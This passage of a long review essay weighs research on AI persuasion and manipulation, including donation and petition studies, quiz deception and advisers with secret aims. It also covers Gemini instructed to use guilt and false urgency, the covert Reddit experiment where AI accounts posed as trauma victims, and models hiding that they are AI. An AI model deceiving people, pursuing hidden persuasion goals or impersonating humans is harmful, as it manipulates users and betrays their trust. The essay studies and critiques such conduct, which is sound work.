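The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose canvassers had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked for about ten minutes with one of 18 canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to use concrete facts to explain what a donation would achieve.

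Claude persuaded people to give a share of their bonus 14.7 percentage points higher than the canvassers did, or about 15p more per person. Measured against a control conversation, Claude's effect was more than three times the canvassers' effect. The first version of the paper put the gap at 10.8 points. In that analysis, Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

Claim density may not be the reason for this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared changes in people's opinions of a petition with whether they signed it. Their first study tested 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The combinations that increased support for the petitions most were no better than the others at getting signatures, with a correlation of 0.05.

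The second study compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of the eight at getting signatures. It still raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy, which let the AI mix all the techniques, raised it by 23.7 points.

The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament needs to be asked to sign now, before they move on to something else, rather than given 37 facts about it.

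Claude's facts in the donation experiment were about the good a gift would do, which may motivate people in a way that facts about an issue do not. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on the six other ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, such as stirring emotions or helping people plan what to do, although the researchers had told it to use only one. Claude may have been good at all of them, or people who have just enjoyed a conversation and given money may tend to rate their partner highly on everything.

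The stakes were also tiny. Giving away 60p that a researcher has just handed you is much easier than donating to a real fundraiser. When AppcoUK raised money for Save the Children, it collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of £36.50 each.

### How much of this is intelligence?

These results suggest that AI doesn't persuade people mainly by understanding them. The AI did not beat the debaters when both wrote short messages at the same speed, but it should have if its main advantage were better insight into other minds. This fits the earlier experiments, in which o3 persuaded people by telling them a great deal and asking them very little. In Bostrom's terms, AI won these contests mostly through speed rather than quality.

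However, most people couldn't come close to tying with coached world championship debaters. The handicapped AI also seems to have used its words well. Based on the averages above, it made about four claims per 100 words, roughly twice as many as at full length, so it must have left out a lot of less useful material.

Making relevant claims also requires ability. Suppose you want to persuade a roofer that the state pension age should rise. He wants to know how he is supposed to climb ladders at 68, and reciting thirty statistics about life expectancy won't answer that. To answer him, you have to notice his objection, know something about early retirement for people in physical jobs, and explain it in terms he can follow. A statistic that answers his objection adds no more to a count of fact-checkable claims than one that bores him.

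The studies therefore don't show whether a more intelligent persuader would choose better claims. An experiment could test this by having several models of different capability each make exactly ten claims per conversation. If the weakest model did as well as the strongest, persuasion would depend almost entirely on the number of claims. If the strongest did much better, the choice of claims would matter, and intelligence could still be important. Even then, intelligence might help because the model knows more about the topic, such as pensions, and not because it understands people better.

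AI persuasion can still be harmful. A company that wants to change opinions about a policy may not care whether its chatbot understands people, as long as it persuades them.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back. About ten months had passed since the typical conversation in the first two experiments, and about five since those with canvassers. They compared the effects immediately after the conversation with what was left:

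| Persuader | Immediately afterwards | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

In a follow-up months later, AI had kept about 15% of its effect and humans about 5%, but AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't.

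How much this fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A political campaign that talks to voters in January would have little effect left by autumn, unless repeated conversations sustained it, which the researchers haven't yet tested. But someone who wants a password only needs the target to stay convinced long enough to type it.

### Who and what the experiments left out

The debaters and canvassers were strong opponents, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better. The chat system may also have slowed the humans down. They couldn't start typing their next message while waiting for a reply, or paste in the prepared answers that a professional who hears the same objection every day would normally have saved.

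All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. In ordinary life, many persuasive messages come from friends, doctors or colleagues, and AI may not have the same advantage over people whom the target already trusts. The experiments also used only text. Humans might do better in person, where they can build rapport, though Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text. The results show that AI can beat experts at two kinds of written persuasion, arguing about policy and asking for small donations, but this is not enough to establish superhuman persuasion across several kinds of task.

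AI has done worse than humans at debt collection, which is a harder task. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. In one experiment, the lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers. By the fifth day, AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. On the first call that borrowers answered, those who talked to AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay. They were also less likely to keep the promises they made.

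The technology's most important upgrade came in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its conversations were shorter than those of the human callers. A modern model would surely talk better. But Choi and colleagues suggest that people may also feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, and better conversation might not change that.

Whether people know they are talking to an AI could therefore matter a great deal. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled humans did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by saying that they were AI. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Perhaps disclosure matters less for an argument about the monarchy, which is equally good whoever makes it, than for a promise, which people may keep so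 as not to let someone down. An AI that passed itself off as human could avoid the problem, and participants in the 2026 experiments didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

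## Do deception and pressure work better than honest argument?

Most of the experiments so far tested open persuasion, in which someone made a case for a policy or a charity and participants could weigh it. But the argument about AI risk mainly concerns manipulation.

Manipulation might work better than honest argument because a manipulator has more options. An honest persuader can use only true claims, while a liar can also invent claims when the truth doesn't help. Some requests also have no good honest argument behind them. For example, a fraudster can't give an accounts clerk a sound reason to pay, so honest argument alone would never succeed.

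Deception and pressure might also work worse than honest argument. A mechanic who truthfully tells you that your brake pads are worn can show them to you, but one who is lying has to hope you don't ask to see them. People who feel pressured may resist more, and people who catch a lie may stop believing the liar's true statements too. If customers know that a garage often lies, they will discount whatever its mechanics tell them, so the mechanics will gain little from being free to invent things.

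The earlier experiments offer only hints. More persuasive AI models tended to be less accurate, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade as well as accurate ones, but nobody had told those models to deceive. Testing whether manipulation works better requires changing only the persuader's method, and few researchers have managed to do this.

### Right and wrong answers

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, which compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid human persuaders, also compared truth with falsehood. For each question, chance decided whether the persuader had to push the right answer or the wrong one. Another group took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of the answers right. The table shows how often the others were right:

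| Persuader | Pushing the right answer | Pushing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (up 12.2 points) | 55.1% (down 15.1 points) |
| Paid humans | 78.0% (up 7.8 points) | 62.4% (down 7.8 points) |

Claude changed people's scores slightly more by deceiving them than by helping them, while human persuaders did equally well at both. But people got about 30% of the answers wrong by themselves, so honest help could raise their score by 30 points at most, while deception could lower it by 70. Relative to those limits, Claude's honest help worked nearly twice as well as its deception. It corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong, while deception made them miss about 22% of those they would have got right.

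Honesty and deception look about equally powerful if we compare odds instead. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer when it was honest and roughly halved them when it was deceptive. Its lead over the humans also looks bigger for deception in percentage points, but about the same for both in odds. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show which works better, though arguing for a falsehood was evidently not much of a handicap.

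In a follow-up with another AI model, DeepSeek v3, deception had a larger effect than honest help, measured in either points or odds. Honest help raised scores by 8.3 points, and deception lowered them by 17.5. However, some of the questions were different and covered conspiracy theories and personal finance, which people may have known less about and so been easier to deceive on.

Deception also reduced people's trust in the AI. Claude's influence fell over the ten questions mainly when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. After someone confidently rejected one of these wrong answers, the share of Claude's later suggestions they followed fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Rejecting a human partner's wrong answer in the same way made almost no difference. Perhaps people see bad advice from another person as an honest mistake, but see bad advice from a fluent, confident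 AI as a reason to doubt everything it tells them. This loss of trust would matter much more for a system that advises the same people every day than for a fraudster who needs only one lie to work.

Unlike most victims of deception, quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful. The rules also banned them from searching the web.

### Hiding what the adviser wants

An adviser can also deceive people about its own aims. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions with advice from GPT-4o. Some decisions were financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness trackers included one that didn't exist and one that looked cheap but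 required a subscription.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the assistant. One tried to help, one secretly tried to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same secret aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation, and the researchers counted how often their favourite changed to a harmful option:

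| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Secret aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Secret aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The neutral assistant's financial figure is uncertain because the paper's summary gives a different figure, 35.8%. With either figure, the secret aim made a large difference, but the researchers detected no effect from the list of tactics.

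These results don't show that manipulative tactics are useless. The assistant without the list also had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities before replying. It had presumably learned a lot about manipulation from its training data too. A model that already knows how to manipulate people may gain little from a list of tactics.

The experiment also didn't test an assistant that openly said it was paid to recommend the subscription tracker and then made the best case for it. Some people would still have chosen the tracker after hearing this. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect came from hiding the aim and how much came from hearing only one side.

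The tactics may even have made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of people who used the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their feedback, compared with 13% for the version without it. Each group had only about 40 people, so this could be chance. Participants also weren't spending their own money, and might have looked harder at a tracker they had to pay for.

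### Manipulating often and manipulating well

Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment that measured a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its success. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.

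Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For one group, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent information. A third group read cards that favoured one side. Because the AI had a hidden goal in both sets of conversations, comparing the first two groups comes closer to isolating the effect of the tactics than Sabour's experiment did.

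In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. These percentages are rough because another language model did the counting. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of the difficult ones.

More than three times as much manipulation had surprisingly little effect. Among people who began on the other side, these shares switched to the side the model or the cards favoured:

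| Subject | Cards | AI without instructions to manipulate | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of the AI on twelve outcomes, four for each subject. The manipulative version did reliably better on three, all changes in belief. It was better at getting people to switch sides on health, and at strengthening their existing preferences on health and on finance. It was not reliably better at getting people to act. For example, 40% agreed to sign a petition after talking to the manipulative version and 39% after talking to the other, and about 15% in each group gave up some of their bonus for what they thought was a donation.

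These near-ties don't rule out a moderate effect. On public policy, the true difference in switching could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favour of the less manipulative version to 10 points in favour of the more manipulative one. The two versions also differed only modestly in how often they used manipulative tactics. In five replies, the more manipulative version would have used them in one or two, and the less manipulative version in none or one.

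Health is the exception, but manipulative tactics may not be the reason. People found the less manipulative version especially unhelpful and repetitive on health, perhaps because of Gemini's safety training. They also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable, so its instructions may have just made it better at conversation. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much it manipulated people about supplements.

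People were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it used a few other tactics. Some tactics may backfire, but the model may also have used guilt only when someone was already resisting.

Compared with the cards, the AI did best on finance and worst on health. That ranking depends partly on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and they changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. The AI may therefore have been just as persuasive on health as on finance, despite doing worse against the cards.

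People in different countries responded differently, although the country results don't isolate the AI's influence because the researchers combined people who had talked to it with people who had read cards. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to agree to an action or give up money, but less likely to become firmer in a view they already held. Americans and Britons differed in only 5 of 12 comparisons. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to become firmer in their views and to donate. A manipulator's success rate in one country may therefore be a poor guide to its success rate in another.

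### The covert experiment on Reddit

All these participants had agreed to be in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a University of Zurich study, tested AI on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people mark the replies that change their minds. The accounts didn't disclose that AI had written their comments.

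For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best. Some replies were based only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which an AI had guessed from their earlier posts. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds.

The first two kinds of reply changed the poster's mind 17% and 18% of the time, and the third 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for ordinary comments on the forum. The researchers calculated that the personalised replies did better than 99% of regular users. The guesses about the poster made hardly any difference, which is consistent with most of the evidence on personalisation.

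Some of the accounts lied about who they were. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) found AI posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The experiment had no group in which the AI argued without false identities and none in which it admitted to being an AI, so the results can't show whether deception contributed to its success.

The comparison with humans is weak too. The 3% covers everyone who replied, including people who spent thirty seconds on a comment. A fair test would have randomly assigned some posts to motivated human writers and let them choose the best of several drafts. Comparing the AI with regular users helps, but those users also chose which posts to answer.

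The researchers also left out 583 posts that users later deleted, more than half of the total. If people were more likely to delete posts when nobody had convinced them, the reported success rates would be too high. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts was a success, the average would be about 7%. A mark on ChangeMyView is also easy to earn, since it can mean that someone conceded a single point in a forum they joined to hear objections.

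Critics objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would stop trusting the forum if they suspected they were arguing with bots.

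The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. It later told reporters that the researchers would not publish the study, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The best-known test of AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in a study therefore exists only as a draft with two pages of text and a few charts.

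### Will an AI admit to being one?

AI models readily pose as humans, which is a form of deception. For *RealityTest* (2026), AISI asked people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. It then put their direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Depending on the model, 8% to 92% of answers disclosed that it was an AI.

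The models were less likely to admit to being AI in roles that involved misleading someone, such as a fake dating profile. A one-sentence instruction to hide it brought the rate below 30% even for the models that admitted it most often. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, reports that three models instructed to keep up a human persona never admitted to being AI in 300 attempts.

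Many people won't ask whether they're talking to a bot. Only 31% of the questions AISI collected were direct ones like "Are you a bot?", and people were especially reluctant to ask a possible date, perhaps because a real person might take offence.

Hiding that it is an AI probably helps a manipulator more with some requests than with others. Admitting it badly hurt sales for the AI callers offering loan renewals, but it may matter much less in an argument about politics.

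### What researchers are not allowed to test

No ethics committee would let researchers blackmail someone, or court a lonely widower for six months and then ask for his savings. Researchers normally have to get consent, keep the stakes small and explain any deception afterwards. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, whom fraudsters may seek out, because the experiment might have distressed them.

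The rules also limit how harshly an AI may treat participants. Akbulut and colleagues ran extra conversations in which a language model played the participant, so they could give the manipulator more aggressive instructions. The manipulator then used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate with real people. The simulated participants' behavior may explain some of that increase, but the real participants probably faced milder manipulation than the model was capable of.

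Because of these restrictions, laboratory studies probably understate how well manipulation works compared with honest argument. Researchers can test honest argument at nearly full strength, because making a good case for a higher pension age harms nobody. But they can test only the gentler forms of deception and pressure, briefly and on people who are fairly well protected.

The same rules can also make people look easier to influence than they are. In the DeepMind study, the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants weren't allowed to leave the browser window to look them up. Outside the study, someone with £10,000 at stake can search for the company's name, wait a day or ask a relative. Participants may also be more willing to accept strange advice because they assume that a university or a well-known company won't let them come to harm. The experiments could therefore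 understate the advantage of manipulation over argument while overstating how often either would work when people have a lot to lose.

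## The objection that manipulation is hard

Critics of the argument about AI reply that intelligence gives a manipulator little power over people. In their view, people are on their guard, luck and timing matter more than skill, a changed opinion seldom leads to action, and nobody can manipulate a person who isn't listening. If they are right, the argument's third premise fails, because even a far more intelligent system would gain too little from its intelligence to overcome human resistance.

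### People are on their guard

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues at length that people are vigilant about what others tell them. He reasons that if believing others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have stopped listening, and there would have been no point in talking. Since people do listen, they must have ways of sorting useful messages from harmful ones. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. When these checks give no clear answer, people mostly keep their existing belief. Mercier therefore expects tired or distracted people to become more stubborn, not more gullible.

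People in experiments correctly judge whether someone is lying only about 54% of the time, but they often know nothing about the speaker or the subject, so they have little to go on except the speaker's manner. An accounts clerk who receives a strange invoice can look up what the company ordered, and so may be harder to deceive than that figure suggests.

Election campaigns spend heavily to change people's minds. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on whether campaign contact and advertising change whom Americans vote for in general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes moved people, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns could succeed when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding voters who might care.

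The average effect of zero in general elections is only limited evidence that manipulation would fail in other settings. In a general election, most voters need little more than the party names on the ballot to decide, and the other side is campaigning too. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion worked better in primaries and in votes on single policies, where voters have no party names to guide them. An employee deciding whether to open an attachment also has no party loyalty to rely on.

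Believers in conspiracy theories should be among the hardest people to persuade, because they have usually heard the official account and rejected it. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers describe their theory to GPT-4 and explain what convinced them, and the model then argued against that evidence. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that belief fell by 20% and was still down two months later, a much better result than earlier attempts had achieved. A 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so a typical believer would have come away with doubts but still leaned towards the theory.

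Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, mentions a flaw in the team's analysis. But the effect doesn't rest on a single experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. With an effect of that size, someone who had talked with the AI would end up less convinced than someone who hadn't about 62% of the time.

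AI can also move voters during a campaign. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in 2025, people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in their country's election. In the US, the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved voters who opposed its candidate by about 10 points. Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. According to Simon, the AI persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence, as in AISI's experiments.

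Mercier could accept both results, since he argues that people want good reasons before they change their minds. GPT-4 had good evidence when it argued against conspiracy theories. American voters, who already knew a lot about both candidates, shifted their views least. Persuading people with bad reasons would be stronger evidence against his view, and Claude sometimes did this in the quiz where it argued for wrong answers. But the quiz takers often knew little about the questions and couldn't look anything up, so they could use few of the checks that Mercier describes.

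People may also be less guarded with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who disagreed. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind, because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing back is one way people find out what is wrong with a claim, and they did less of it for a reason unrelated to whether the AI was right.

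However, when to go jogging is a minor decision. The Chinese borrowers who talked to AI debt collectors were less likely to keep their promises than those who talked to humans. Thinking of the other party as a machine may therefore strengthen some kinds of influence and weaken others.

### Luck, timing and skill

Cases like Winston Churchill's lead sceptics to think that persuasion has a low skill ceiling, meaning that a perfect persuader would do only a little better than a competent one. In their view, success otherwise depends on luck, timing and finding willing listeners, as when a stage hypnotist works with volunteers who want the act to succeed. Churchill spent much of the 1930s giving warnings about Germany that the government largely ignored. His speeches helped to rally the country in 1940, but voters removed him from office in 1945. His skill with words can't have changed much over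 those years.

Luck can also look like skill. Suppose 50 canvassers each talk to 100 people, and every canvasser has the same 5% chance of persuading each person. They will each persuade 5 people on average, but the luckiest will typically persuade about 10 and the unluckiest only 1.

The same noise makes persuasion hard to learn. A chess player who blunders usually finds out within a few moves, but a salesperson who loses a sale may never learn whether the cause was the pitch, the price or the customer's mood. Persuaders also have opponents who adapt. When one political party finds a message that works, the other starts looking for an answer, so the advantage may not last.

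Even so, skilled persuaders get better results under controlled conditions. In the contests against AI, the champion debaters did better than ordinary participants, and luck should largely average out over hundreds of conversations.

AI easily beat the professional canvassers, who did no better than talented amateurs despite their long experience. The canvassers may have reached the limit of what they could do in a text chat, but the people they were talking to could still have been persuaded a good deal further.

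An AI system can also learn under better conditions than a canvasser, who seldom finds out how people voted. AISI's reward model learned from more conversations than five typical canvassers had held in their careers, each labelled with its outcome. A future system could spend the equivalent of weeks preparing for one ten-minute conversation, which a human salesperson doesn't have time to do for every customer.

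Timing is also partly a matter of skill. A politician has to hope that the right moment comes during their career, but a fraudster can watch a company and wait until the finance director is on a long flight and can't answer the phone. Greater intelligence would help a manipulator notice such moments, although it wouldn't reveal everything that affects the outcome, such as how well the target slept.

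Still, AI's victories came mainly from giving people more information in less time, so they are weaker evidence for a high ceiling than they seem. Nobody has yet shown how much more persuasive AI could become by choosing its words better.

### From opinion to act

Mercier also argues that people can hold false beliefs without doing much about them. In 2016 a rumour spread that leading Democrats were running a child abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. One believer went there with a rifle. Mercier points out that most of the others did nothing, and some left the restaurant a one-star review, which is a mild response from people who believed children were being abused there. A manipulator who changes what people say in a survey may likewise not change what they do.

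AISI's petition study is the best answer to this objection. According to the figures Faisal reports, one conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed from about 21% to about 40%. Hackenburg and colleagues counted participants as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive messages from the campaign group and pressed the button. Participants could give up at any point. The AI was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

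That result comes from the second of two experiments. In the first, which used older models, signing rose by 12.8 percentage points. People who had talked with the AI also gave the campaign group about 8p more of their bonus. They were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the group when they could have switched it to another charity. But when they could raise extra money for the group by clicking up to 100 times, they made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. A conversation that gets people to do something quick and free may have much less effect when the task is tedious, and even less when it is dangerous.

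Effects on opinions and on acts can differ because signing a petition takes two things. A person has to support it, and then has to go to the trouble of signing. Suppose that 60 people in every 100 support a petition and 35% of those supporters sign it. An AI could try to raise either number:

| What the AI does | Supporters | Share of supporters who sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 35% | 21 |
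| Wins over some opponents | 66 | 35% | 23 |
| Gets more supporters to sign | 60 | 65% | 39 |

In this invented example, winning over six opponents adds only two signatures, while working on people who already agree adds 18. Hackenburg and colleagues also found signs that changing opinions differs from getting signatures. In their first experiment, the versions of the conversation that taught people more also tended to change their opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but learning had no detectable correlation with signing (−0.15).

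Some techniques that worked well for getting signatures hardly involved arguing for the cause. One had people plan when and how they would act, and raised signing by 21.2 points. Another led them through a series of small commitments, from values they shared with the campaign to an explicit pledge, and raised it by 20.6. The effects of all eight techniques were within 7.5 points of one another. For such an easy act, whether the AI encouraged people at all mattered much more than how it did so, which leaves little room for superior intelligence to make a difference.

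Whether a manipulator can use this depends on what the target already wants. An IT helpdesk worker wants to get locked-out colleagues back to work, so a fraudster posing as one only has to get the worker to act on that wish. An engineer who thinks an AI system is dangerous doesn't want to release it, and the petition study gives little reason to expect that a short conversation would make them want to. The doubt about acts is therefore strongest when the act requires sacrifice and the person doesn't want to do it.

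### Getting a hearing

If AI persuades as well as the experiments suggest, its influence should be visible outside them. Tadepalli looks for it in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. Tadepalli adds that if the advertisements had worked, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed, but in key races the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

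This is weak evidence about conversational AI. An advertisement can't answer objections, even if an AI made it. The Republicans might also have lost by more without their advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative. In one campaign, chatbots texted voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Shorter conversations may also have had some effect. Huxiu similarly reports that only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

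These response rates largely explain how conversations can work so well in experiments when campaign contact has almost no effect on average. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, but only 1 in 100 agrees to have one. The average effect over everyone the campaign approached is then a tenth of a point, which would be hard to distinguish from zero even in a large field experiment.

The difficulty of reaching people also keeps the cost of persuasion up. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign that had to persuade 10,000 voters would save between $250,000 and $520,000 out of $1 million. Most campaigns would welcome that saving, but it is modest given that the chatbot's messages cost almost nothing to produce.

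Foreign influence operations have also struggled to attract attention. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for this purpose, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, when its models were much less capable, and successful covert operations may have gone undetected.

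Linch gives more weight to the missing effects than to the experiments, and so places current AI systems somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense. But Linch also cites a test that may have understated a model's ability. Raters paid by OpenAI placed GPT-4o's arguments, written in the style of the ChangeMyView forum, at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum itself, AI reached about the 98th percentile. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments, while the Zurich team counted changed minds.

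### Persuasion by a familiar assistant

A chatbot that people already use has their attention from the start. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where they were easy to notice. Velez and colleagues tested what a company could achieve with a subtler approach.

The researchers built a chatbot service with the usual features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to the service, 3,160 people kept using it for another eight, and the researchers paid them for having at least ten conversations a week. Some of them used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most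 once per conversation. The rest used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Method | Shift in attitudes | Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

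The true value of the 1-point shift could easily be zero.

The covert chatbot had few openings to discuss basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic partly because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of users in the covert group had come across it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

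Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. If the covert instructions had no effect on people who never saw basic income mentioned, the average effect on those who did would be 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert arguments were also brief and rare. Users had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot was arguing for it, and 1.8 if it was arguing against it.

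Secrecy itself may not have hindered the chatbot much. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to favour social media with some users and be even-handed with the rest. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. Hidden bias can evidently shift attitudes when people are already discussing the subject, as they are when they ask a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy.

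Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to argue openly to have a meaningful effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. Their main comparison somewhat favours open persuasion, because they measured its effect straight after the conversation, before it could fade. A company with hundreds of millions of users might also be satisfied with a very small shift, since one percentage point can decide a close vote.

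### Attachment to AI

People who grow attached to a chatbot may give it many more chances to manipulate them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity in varying amounts. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and confided in the user.

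At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, people grew more attached. They felt sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, by about 6 points, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency.

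Much of this would have happened with a cold AI too. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person developed the pattern. If they also talked about personal matters instead of politics, there was one extra person for every 11. Too much warmth put people off, and attachment was strongest at a moderate level. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that level.

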